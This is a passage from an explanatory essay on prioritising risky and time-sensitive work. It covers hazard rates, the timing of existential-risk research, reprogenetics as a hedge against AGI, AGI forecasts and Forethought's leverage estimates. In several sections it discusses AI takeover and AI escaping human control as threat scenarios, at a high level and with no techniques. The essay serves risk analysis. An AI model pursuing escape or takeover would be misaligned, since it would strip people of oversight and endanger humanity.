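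The argument assumes that the two theories measure value on the same scale. It also applies the fanatic's method, expected utility, to the choice between theories, and anyone who doubts that method for gambles has the same reason to doubt it here. So the argument should persuade few people who were not already close to being fanatics, though it is a problem for anyone who wants to use expected utility for one of these kinds of choice but not the other.

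The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a position in between. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can always avoid fanaticism without breaking one of three very plausible principles: that preferences should never run in a circle, that they should meet a minimal requirement to favor better outcomes, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. He thinks the positive case for fanaticism needs premises that are more doubtful. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of either view. If he is right, one funder may support the positronium research and another may refuse without either reasoning badly.

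The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell criticised the argument about ancient Egypt, but Wilkinson still maintains in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that its premises hold up.

### The wish to make a difference oneself

Someone who doesn't want facts about ancient Egypt to affect her decisions could count only the difference she herself makes. Many donors already think this way, and they often want to be fairly sure they have helped. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this desire can conflict with benevolence, the desire that the world be better. People who want to make a difference and are also risk-averse can choose an option that gives the world worse prospects by any standard.

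Suppose an epidemic has a 50% chance of striking a region. The region's welfare will be 10 without an epidemic and 0 with one. A donor can fund either a clinic, which adds 1 in both cases, or a vaccine, which adds 12 if there is an epidemic and nothing if there isn't. The vaccine can add more than the 10 lost to the epidemic because the same campaign would also clear up other infections.

| Donor's choice | Welfare without an epidemic | Welfare with an epidemic | Difference the donor makes |
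|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 11 | 1 | 1 for certain |
| Vaccine | 10 | 12 | 0 or 12, with equal chances |

A donor who insists on being sure to make a difference chooses the clinic. But the vaccine gives the region equal chances of a welfare level of 10 or 12, while the clinic gives it equal chances of 11 or 1. The region is therefore at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare with the vaccine, which statisticians call stochastic dominance. The vaccine looks risky only when she focuses on the difference her own money makes. If she cares about the region, she should choose the vaccine even if she hates risk, because it removes the danger of a very bad year.

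The same wish can also lead a group to a result that every member would think worse for the world. Imagine 1,000 donors who can each either save one person for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If each wants to be sure of having saved someone, they save 1,000 people in total. If they all took the gamble, they would save 2,000 on average, with only about a 3% chance of saving fewer than 1,000, but nearly all of them would have to accept that their own money had saved no one.

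Donors who want to make a difference personally may not do so by backing programmes that will probably succeed, because most of those programmes, like the safe one in the earlier example, would probably have succeeded without them.

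## How does a deadline change what is worth pursuing?

The comparison between the safe programme and the long shot left out how long each would take. If the long shot needs fifteen years and the disaster it is meant to prevent may strike within ten, even a success could come too late. People who worry about this usually call the problem urgent, and often say it should come first.

Urgency is the loss from delay. If G(t) is the net gain from an effort that begins t years from now, a year's delay loses G(0) − G(1). Importance is how much is at stake, and tractability is how much the effort would raise the chance of success. A cheap concert ticket that goes off sale at midnight is urgent but unimportant. Choosing a site for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years is important, but may lose little by waiting until next year. When a hurricane is due to reach a city tomorrow,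 evacuating the city is urgent, but trying to stop the storm isn't, despite the high stakes and close deadline, because the attempt would achieve nothing even today. Shaw's label "urgent science" suggests that delay causes a loss but doesn't show how large the loss is.

### The hazard rate

A deadline is the date after which success no longer helps, and often nobody knows when it will fall. The hazard rate is the chance that it falls in the coming year, given that it has not fallen yet. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance that a programme lasting T years finishes in time is (1 − h)^T, so

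gain after allowing for the deadline = gain × (1 − h)^T.

In the earlier example, spending the budget on the long shot gave a gain of 30, and spending it on the safe programme gave a gain of 2. Suppose the long shot takes 15 years, while the safe programme produces its results immediately and so keeps its gain of 2.

| Yearly hazard rate | Chance that the deadline has not fallen after 15 years | Long shot's expected gain |
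|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30 |
| 1% | 86% | 25.8 |
| 5% | 46% | 13.9 |
| 10% | 21% | 6.2 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 1.06 |

At a hazard rate of 5%, the long shot loses more than half its value but still gains about seven times as much as the safe programme. The two tie at about 16.5%, and at 20% the long shot gains about half as much as the safe programme. Speed can matter as much as the odds here. At a 20% hazard rate, a long shot that took 12 years instead of 15 would be slightly ahead, with a gain of 2.06. The calculation assumes that a success has its full value before the deadline and none afterwards, and that the long shot produces nothing useful along the way.

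A funder who doesn't know the hazard rate should average the gains expected at each possible rate, not the rates themselves. If 5% and 20% are equally likely, the long shot's expected gain is halfway between 13.9 and 1.06, or about 7.5. Using the average rate of 12.5% would give only 4.0. Most of the long shot's expected gain comes from the possibility that the rate is low and there is plenty of time.

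The hazard rate may also change from year to year. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* describes the risk from asteroids as spread roughly evenly over time, whereas climate change is likely to have moderate effects soon and potentially large ones later. Some deadlines are fixed dates. A constant hazard of 5% a year means an average wait of 20 years. If people instead knew that the deadline was exactly 20 years away, the long shot would keep its whole gain of 30 if it started within five years and would be worthless if it started later.

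### Which programme loses more by waiting?

A deadline makes slow programmes less valuable, but it can also be a reason to start them first. If a programme takes T years, delaying it by a year moves its finish from year T to year T + 1. The delay makes the programme lose its value only if the deadline falls in that extra year, so it reduces the expected gain by a share equal to that year's hazard rate.

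With a constant hazard of 5%, both programmes lose 5% of their value by waiting a year. That is 0.7 for the long shot and 0.1 for the safe programme, so the long shot loses more simply because it is worth more. At a constant hazard of 20%, the losses are 0.2 and 0.4, and the safe programme should go first.

A rising hazard is a further reason to start a slow programme early. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% for ten years and 20% after that. The long shot's expected gain is 8.9. A year's delay would reduce that by a fifth, or 1.8, but would reduce the safe programme's gain by only 0.02. If the funder can pay for one programme this year and the other next year, starting with the long shot gains 10.9 in total, against 9.1 for the opposite order. If the danger is high now and will soon fall, as in Sagan's time of perils, a quick programme loses a larger share of its expected gain by waiting than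 a slow one that will finish after the danger has passed.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

Besides the risk of missing the deadline, delay matters because a year of work may be more useful at one time than at another. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then discover that another danger was more serious, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

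Ord thinks specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Whether that justifies waiting depends on the hazard, meaning the chance each year that time runs out. If research would be ten times as useful in ten years, waiting multiplies its expected value by about six at a 5% hazard (10 × 0.95^10). At 20%, the advantage nearly disappears, because the chance of still having time in ten years is only 11%.

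Other kinds of work are more valuable early. One is what Ord calls course-setting, which means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, correcting it. The sooner people adopt a better course, the longer it helps. Similarly, people who train early have more years to use their skills. Early work can also make a field grow. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too quickly might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

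Some research also has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and a problem that needs ten discoveries in a row may similarly need an early start. Ord calls this consideration serial depth and is least certain of it. The examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most, so they don't show that research has to begin decades ahead.

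Toby Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on course-setting, training and growth, and do more of the direct research later. He relied partly on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. His advice is weaker if such AI may arrive much sooner, and he argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now on the safety of AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

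### Preparing for an early deadline

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct research early on, even if an early deadline is unlikely. People will have done less work by an early deadline than by a late one, so an extra year of work adds more if the deadline comes early.

The earlier problem, which needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the deadline falls after 100 researcher-years of work and an 80% chance that it falls after 1,000. One more researcher-year raises the chance of success by 0.14 percentage points if the deadline is early and 0.014 if it is late. Weighted by the probability of each deadline, these gains are about 0.029 and 0.012 points. The early deadline therefore accounts for about 70% of the expected benefit of the extra work, even though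 it is only a quarter as likely as the late one.

Cotton-Barratt's first model adds an allowance for nearsightedness. The value of a little extra work aimed at a scenario X is proportional to

p(X) × n(X) / r(X)

where p(X) is the probability that X is the scenario people face, n(X) is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r(X) is all the work people will do on it before they need a solution. He applied this to AI safety, comparing the arrival of human-level AI within 20 years with its arrival 20 to 70 years away. He collected estimates from researchers at his institute. Their median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely, that work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes extra work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable.

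The first model assumes that work today has no influence on how much others do later. The second assumes the opposite extreme, that each field grows exponentially until people need the solution, and that anyone who increases the work done so far by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%. The value of extra work then depends on how much has already been done, not on the total before the deadline. The researchers' median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work so far. That favours extra work on the early scenario, but not by enough to make up for its lower probability (0.22 × 3 = 0.66), so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

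Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He draws only a weak conclusion in favour of the early scenario, and the estimates can't support a stronger one. The five guesses about how much more work the later scenario would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. Varying that figure alone changes the first model's answer from 0.46, which favours the later scenario, to 9.9, which favours the early one. The estimates also date from 2015. The reasoning about early deadlines holds up better than the numbers, and Ord added a note to his own essay accepting it as a major reason for early research.

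Even if an early deadline deserves more attention, people may be reluctant to prepare for one. Cotton-Barratt points out that if it doesn't come, it will probably seem in hindsight to have been very unlikely, and anyone who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted their time. He also warns that a field that sounds too confident about an early deadline could lose credibility when the date passes, making it harder to get attention for a later deadline, which is more likely.

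### How time pressure changes the search for a solution

A deadline can also change how people look for a solution. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models someone who has to solve a problem by a known date. Its main example is an entrepreneur who needs a success before her funding runs out. She can work on her original idea, which might be fundamentally flawed, or look for a better approach. She would still need time to put a better approach into practice, so finding one on the last day is worthless.

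The economists' illustrations start with a 75% chance that the original idea is sound. If we count their units of time as years, a sound idea takes 16 months on average to succeed, finding a better approach takes a year, and putting it into practice takes another year. All three times are random. A year of unsuccessful work on the original idea lowers her confidence in it from 75% to 59%, because a sound idea might well have succeeded by then. With a deadline three years away, these assumptions give the following chances:

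| Plan, unless something succeeds sooner | Chance of a solution within three years |
|---|---|
| Original idea throughout | 67% |
| Original idea for a year, search for a year, original idea for a year | 76% |
| Search for a year, original idea for two years | 80% |
| Search for two years, original idea for a year | 82% |

Under any of these plans, if she finds a better approach, she spends the rest of her time using it. The two middle plans devote the same time to each activity, but searching first raises the chance of success by about four percentage points because it leaves more time to use what she finds.

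She may still prefer to start with the original idea. Effort is costly in the model, so an early success would save her time and money. If she is confident enough in the idea and the deadline is far away, her best plan is to try it first, then search, and return to it if the search fails. Carnehl and Schneider call the last stage a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. When very little time remains, trying the original idea is better than searching, even if she has come to doubt it, because it might still work at once.

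A deadline makes slow approaches less attractive, but it can favour unlikely ones. A longer deadline may tempt an entrepreneur to gamble on her first idea, whereas a somewhat shorter one may lead her to start with careful research. Being more confident at the outset can even lower her overall chance of success, because she puts off searching for alternatives. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that governments may make a similar mistake with climate targets if they subsidise electric cars first and consider deeper changes only when the subsidies fall short.

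These results depend on the deadline being fixed and foreseeable, effort being a burden, and the search eventually finding something useful if it continued. If the deadline were infinitely far away, she would never return to the original idea after leaving it. If effort were no burden, she would never try the original idea before searching. The model explains why a sensible person might start too soon on a first idea, but the paper's evidence that this happens comes mainly from case studies of start-ups.

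### When should a patient funder aim far ahead?

Time also matters when a discovery is useful mainly because of what later researchers can do with it. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2024) represent questions as points on a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so each known answer helps people guess the ones nearby. The variance of a guess, a measure of its uncertainty, increases with distance from known answers, and the guess stops being useful when its variance reaches a level q.

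If researchers know the answers only up to a certain point, the discovery with the greatest immediate benefit is 3q beyond it. A nearer discovery helps with fewer new questions, while one much further away leaves a gap where guesses are too uncertain to use. The benefit is 1.5q at a distance of 3q, but only about 1.15q at 6q. Carnehl and Schneider call any discovery beyond 3q a moonshot.

If research costs nothing, a moonshot is never the best choice. Suppose a moonshot answers a question 6q away from existing knowledge, and the next researcher fills the gap at 3q. Two ordinary steps of 3q each would have led to the same knowledge, and people would have had more useful knowledge after the first step.

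The comparison changes when research takes a lot of effort. Researchers in the model gain only from the immediate benefits of their discoveries, so they then choose questions too close to existing knowledge and fail too often. A moonshot helps the next researcher by leaving known answers on both sides of the questions in between. The question halfway to 6q then has a variance of 1.5q, compared with 3q for a question the same distance beyond the frontier. The lower variance makes it easier to answer, so the next researcher is more likely to succeed.

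Carnehl and Schneider prove that a moonshot is best only if research costs are moderate and the funder is patient enough to value later discoveries. If costs are very high, the next researcher will probably fail anyway. An earlier version of the paper (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) compared a moonshot at 6q with an ordinary step at one moderate level of cost. The moonshot was better only if the funder valued a benefit one period later at more than about 60% of its value now. If a period lasts five years and the hazard rate is the only reason to discount, a yearly hazard of 5% puts the later benefit at 77% of its present value, so the moonshot is better. A yearly hazard of 10% puts it at 59%, which is just too low.

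In *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that this is a weaker case for moonshots than it may seem. He finds that without research costs, a planner would always prefer ordinary steps, even over three periods. By his calculation, three ordinary steps are worth 9, while the most favourable moonshot plan is worth about 8.64. This agrees with Carnehl and Schneider's own result for research without costs. He argues that moonshots help only because costs distort what later researchers do. If a funder could remove those costs, it would have no reason to aim so far ahead.

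The model is also less relevant to long shots than the word "moonshot" suggests, because in its main comparison a funder who chooses the distant question gets the answer for certain, at no cost. The result supports paying for discoveries that will be useful mainly later, but a funder still has to estimate the chance of making them.

### Is the urgent thing the best thing to do?

A high hazard rate lowers the value of any programme that takes a long time, even though people often cite a close danger as a reason to put a programme first. A programme that would lapse if it waited may still gain less than a slower one.

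Suppose a third programme gains 2 if it starts this year and nothing if it starts later. At a 5% hazard, the 15-year long shot gains 13.9 if it starts now and 13.2 if it starts next year. A funder that can pay for one programme this year and another next year should start with the urgent one, for a total gain of 15.2. Starting with the long shot would gain only 13.9, because the urgent programme would lapse. But a funder that can pay for only one programme in total should choose the long shot.

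The urgency is the same in both cases, so urgency alone doesn't show that something is the best thing to do. The argument also needs the premise that doing the urgent thing now gains more than the best plan that postpones or omits it. That premise is true with two budgets, because the long shot can wait with little loss, but false with one, because the urgent programme would displace the long shot.

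## Should work start now if it will probably finish too late?

The long shot in the last example needed 15 years. Human intelligence amplification, which means making people far more intelligent than they would otherwise have been, could need 40 or 50. A few people want to speed it up as a protection against dangerous AI, although many forecasters expect the danger much sooner. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), one of the people working on this, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve the problem, and he doesn't think anybody is.

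His preferred method is reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of embryos or of the cells that become eggs and sperm. He would like parents to have the option of a child with an expected IQ of about 175, a level that roughly one person in a million reaches today. He hopes that some of these children would grow up to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, or find another way to avoid a catastrophe.

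### Children who grow up too late

The obvious objection is that children take too long to grow up. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within a decade or two, even children born today would still be at school or just starting work. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but Benson-Tilsen uses the term for a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation.

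In his 2026 answer to the objection, he accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. He also agrees that a way to make adults more intelligent would be better if it worked sooner, and says he would probably drop his own work to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But he thinks funders draw too strong a conclusion when they tell him AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to matter.

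Benson-Tilsen first argues that the field is neglected, asking whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on intelligence amplification. If the added chance of success is proportional to new effort divided by past effort, as in the model of unknown difficulty, the third person adds about a thousand times as much as the 3,000th, provided the problems are equally tractable. However, he also counts on progress in statistical genetics, reproductive medicine and stem-cell biology, which are advancing without help from people worried about AI. If most of the necessary work is happening in those fields, the newcomer is joining many more than two people.

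Benson-Tilsen also thinks the date of AGI is too uncertain for anyone to be more than about 80% confident that it will arrive within 15 years. And he sees few other remaining paths to success. He compares solving alignment in 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in the same time. His top priority is a pause in AGI development, but he says people would need to use the pause to develop a lasting solution. In *New cause area*, an earlier appeal for intelligence amplification, he also treats a pause as the main hope if AGI is close and argues that people will still need a path to success in the long run.

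He says that if there is only one out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. That is correct as long as the longer pause delays every possible AGI arrival date by a year, because all that matters is whether the out comes before AGI. If there are several outs, the extra year of pause is worth more because it gives all of them more time.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods would be much faster without a huge investment. Geneticists can learn which genes affect intelligence by studying people who are already alive, whereas someone testing a treatment on an adult brain might wait a year for a single result. Adult brains are also less flexible, and drugs, cells and electrodes are hard to deliver to them on a large scale. He thinks the necessary experiments could take decades. He may be right, but he is comparing a method he has studied closely with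 a group of methods that few people have tried to develop.

### Would the programme do more good than harm?

A programme that produced many brilliant people could also speed up AGI, because some of them would choose to build it. One critic argues that adding highly intelligent people to those thinking about AGI has already sped it up. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen agrees that the concern is valid but expects the benefits to outweigh it. He reasons that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best, so raising it would probably help.

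That argument leaves out timing. A more talented world might be better at alignment and still build AGI before solving it. Benson-Tilsen's argument about trial and error is more persuasive. Developers can learn from an AI system that fails to become powerful, but if a powerful one escapes control, there may be no second attempt. Safety therefore depends more than development does on getting the theory right in advance, so extra brainpower could help safety researchers more than developers. If he is wrong and it helps developers more, speeding up the programme would increase the danger.

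The children's safety is a separate concern. Critics warn that small genetic effects may not add up when parents combine many of them, and that side effects could take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen replies that the effects look additive up to about two standard deviations from the average, or an IQ of 130. His target of 175 is five standard deviations above average, and he lists the consequences of pushing genetic scores that far as an open question. Scientists would also have to learn to grow eggs or sperm from other cells without damaging the DNA.

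Unlike adults who volunteer for an experiment on their own brains, future children can't consent to their parents' genetic choices. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents already make many choices for their children, and he wants the sector to collect reports from children who later believe those genetic choices wronged them. Other critics point to the history of eugenics, in which governments forcibly sterilised people. He regards reprogenetics under parents' control as opposed to eugenics, but admits that an authoritarian government might use the technology to select for obedience. He also worries about treating children as instruments, and wants society to judge the technology mainly by whether it is good for them.

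In a July interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin 2026), Ord used genetic engineering as an example of moral change. Around 1900, he said, intellectuals generally assumed that people would alter the makeup of future generations once they knew how. People later gained much of that ability but largely stopped wanting to use it. Advocates of reprogenetics would have to overcome that reluctance, which lowers the programme's chance of success even if the science works.

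### What a faster programme is worth

Benson-Tilsen supports his case with a calculation. Suppose that AGI will destroy humanity unless an out comes first, and that amplified people would provide one 50 years from now. If extra effort brings that date forward to year 40, it saves humanity whenever AGI would have arrived in between. With a constant yearly hazard rate h, the chance of that is

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

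At a hazard of 5%, the two terms are 12.9% and 7.7%, so the effort cuts the risk by 5.2 percentage points. At 10%, they are 1.5% and 0.5%, so the cut is about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen's figures are therefore correct, and he is right that a 10% hazard is an aggressive forecast, since it gives AGI an even chance of arriving within seven years.

Ten years is a large speed-up, though. If the amplified children need 20 years to grow up and train, only the other 30 years can be shortened, and saving ten years means cutting them by a third. Moving success from year 50 to year 49 lowers the risk by only 0.4 points at a 5% hazard and 0.06 points at 10%. These gains are less than a tenth of those from the ten-year speed-up, because people are least likely to reach the last year of the decade before AGI.

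The result also depends on how much of the forecast falls in the next few years:

| Forecast | Chance of AGI within ten years | Risk reduction if success comes in year 40, not 50 | Risk reduction if success comes in year 49, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year throughout | 40% | 5.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% a year throughout | 65% | 1.0 point | 0.06 points |
| 90% within ten years, then 5% a year | 90% | 0.9 points | 0.07 points |
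| 99% within ten years, then 5% a year | 99% | 0.09 points | 0.007 points |

Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within a decade gets almost the same result as someone who expects a steady 10% chance each year, because both think there is only about a 2% chance that AGI will still not have arrived in 40 years. They disagree sharply only about the nearer term. If the first person were instead 99% sure that AGI will arrive within a decade, the gain would fall by another factor of ten, and the objection to reprogenetics would become very strong.

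All these figures assume that the programme works, that the extra effort speeds it up, that AGI would otherwise be fatal and that amplified people would prevent the disaster. Suppose the programme has a 30% chance of working, the effort has a 50% chance of saving a year, and there is a 50% chance that the other two assumptions are both true. Multiplying these gives a 7.5% chance that all four hold. The one-year gain then falls from 0.4 points to 0.03 at a 5% hazard, and from 0.06 to about 0.004 at 10%.

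Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or three chances in 10,000, would be an extraordinary return on one person's career, but a poor one if it took most of the money available for AI safety. Nobody has a good estimate of how much effort it takes to finish the work a year sooner. The size of the catastrophe isn't a reason to favor this work over other AI safety work, which aims to prevent the same catastrophe.

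A successful pause would considerably strengthen the case for starting now. Suppose governments stop AGI development completely for 20 years and the hazard then becomes 10% a year. Finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 would cut the risk by 7.9 percentage points, compared with about 1 point without a pause. Even a one in ten chance of such a pause raises the expected cut to about 1.7 points. So people who expect AGI soon may still have a reason to fund slow work if they think governments might stop it.

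### How soon do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, and they define it differently. In a March 2026 essay on broad timelines, Ord collected several forecasts and added his own for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress.

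| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Median year | Middle 80% of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 | Not given |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | About 2029 to 2126 |
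| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Not given |

Some of the gap between the medians comes from the different definitions. But the range within one person's forecast can be wider than the gap between two people's medians. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AGI soon, and the most likely year in his forecast is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that AGI will arrive by then. Ord kept his median of 2038 in the July interview, but told Wiblin he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

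Forecasts can also change quickly. Ord cites a chart showing that, over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. A calculation about year 40 should not depend on an exact forecast.

Ord's forecast is fairly favourable to slow programmes. If we spread the probability between his median and the end of his range evenly on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 27% chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived in 40 years. Finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 then cuts the risk that AI arrives first by about 4 percentage points, before allowing for the programme's own uncertainties. But the same forecast gives slightly more than an even chance that transformative AI arrives within 15 years, in which case Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics would hardly help. On Kokotajlo's forecast, there is only about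 a 10% chance that AGI arrives more than 25 years from now, and only part of that probability falls between years 40 and 50.

Benson-Tilsen and the AI researcher Abram Demski debated the evidence for short timelines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (July 2025). Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. He pointed out that language models had gone from roughly primary-school writing to graduate-level work in about six years, and thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level.

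Benson-Tilsen replied that if the models learned mainly by copying human work, they could stall at about the level of the people they copied, and this would be no coincidence. Demski agreed that this defeated his simple argument. But he noted that developers had since begun training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets the models discover methods not found in human writing. He also argued that developers don't need to understand every obstacle in advance, because they can keep trying after each failure.

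Some of the evidence in that debate is already out of date. Demski reported that models made basic errors when he asked them to prove new theorems, but by July 2026 an AI system had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ord found the result impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. He still doubts that such systems can decide which questions are worth asking or create new theories.

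This progress makes a long wait for AGI less likely than it seemed in 2025, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. Demski said his median estimate had varied from a few years to several decades, depending on whom he had talked to most recently. Someone whose estimate varies that much has good reason to plan for both a short wait and a long one.

### Which scenario gives work the most leverage?

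Everyone who works on AI risk has to decide which arrival dates to plan for, and as Cotton-Barratt argued, the likeliest isn't necessarily the best choice. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, calls the good that work would do if a given scenario turned out to be the real one its leverage. The expected value of work aimed at a single scenario is then

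probability of the scenario × leverage.

The note compares the leverage of three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves out the probabilities.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches automation first. AI then improves very fast, with no binding international agreements on it. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI like today's, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. By 2045, the United States and China are equally likely to lead, progress after automation is probably slower, and people concerned about safety have had nearly 20 more years to prepare.

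Forethought divides leverage according to what the work is for. Some people try to prevent an AI takeover, and the value of their work is

cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Others try to make the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of their work is

increase in the future's value × chance of avoiding a takeover.

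People often argue that short timelines have the most leverage because they are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover. Forethought accepts both points but says the argument ignores how good the future would be if takeover were avoided. Cutting the risk by one percentage point achieves more when that future is better.

Two people at Forethought, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated that value for each scenario. They treated nearly all the value as coming from futures close to the best possible, and multiplied four probabilities: that nobody gains extreme power, that civilisation avoids other catastrophes, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society reflects and compromises well. Multiplying their numbers gives these scores:

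| Estimate of the future's value without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note gives Mia's 2045 score as 0.14, but her four probabilities (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to 0.16. Her 2035 score is therefore about 75% higher than her 2045 score, not the 93% given in the note. The correction doesn't change the order of her scores. Both estimators think the future is most valuable if automation comes in 2035, mainly because they consider extreme concentration of power more likely in the 2027 scenario and expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

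The 2035 scores are about 30% higher than the 2027 scores in Mia's case and 54% higher in Will's. If a researcher could cut takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to cut it in the 2027 scenario by more than about 1.3 points on Mia's scores, or 1.5 on Will's, for the earlier date to offer more leverage. If she also thought 2035 was twice as likely, she would need to cut it by more than about 2.6 or 3.1 points, respectively.

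Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have that much more effect if timelines are short, because there would be no time to train anyone else. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, since they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. Resources can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, to which many people in the field belong, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for the eight years between the first two scenarios, its resources would be roughly two to six times larger.

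Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future, rather than to prevent a takeover, plan for dates more than ten years away. It expects takeover to be less likely in those scenarios, so an improvement has a better chance of lasting long enough to matter. But it doesn't know whether such improvements would be easier or harder to make then.

Forethought published these estimates as a rough note, and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. If we give Mia's 2027 scenario the same chances of good values and good reflection as her 2035 scenario, its score rises to 0.26 and nearly all the difference disappears. Will puts the chance that people with good enough values have influence in the 2027 scenario at 16%, and Mia puts it at 57%. The general advice to consider what happens after the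 immediate danger is more reliable than the ranking.

Most of the benefit from reprogenetics would come after all of these scenarios, since someone born in 2027 would not turn 18 until 2045. Forethought also expects governments, donors and researchers to put more resources into preventing a takeover if AI takes longer to arrive. Benson-Tilsen's calculation assumes that humanity is lost unless amplified people save it. If other efforts have a good chance of solving the problem by year 40, speeding up reprogenetics adds less.

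### One date or a range of dates?

Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much about when transformative AI will arrive for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. He recommends adopting what he calls broad timelines, a forecast that takes both early and late dates seriously. Kokotajlo, for example, forecasts a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later still. A plan made only for the next term would suit the most likely period, but there would be a 65% chance that transformative AI arrived in a different one.

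Ord thinks governments and the wider world should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. For example, a new book of his own would need about five years to have much influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. The book would therefore keep 80% of its value without a deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

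This reasoning becomes weaker as projects get longer. On our reading of his forecast, a 40-year programme would keep only about 27% of its value, so it would have to be almost four times as good as an immediate alternative to match it. Ord's examples also became useful long before 40 years had passed. In 2009, he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people had joined within 17 years.

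A commenter on Ord's essay argues that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. In the commenter's view, people can plan more easily for AI that arrives early because less will have changed by then, and they can prevent more harm because the risk is higher. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI arrives early.

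The difference in how much a project gains under each date can matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. A project designed for an early date gains 10 if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late, for an expected gain of 5.8. A project designed for a late date gains 1 if AI comes early and 8 if it comes late, for an expected gain of 5.9. The expected gains are almost equal, although the late date is more than twice as likely.

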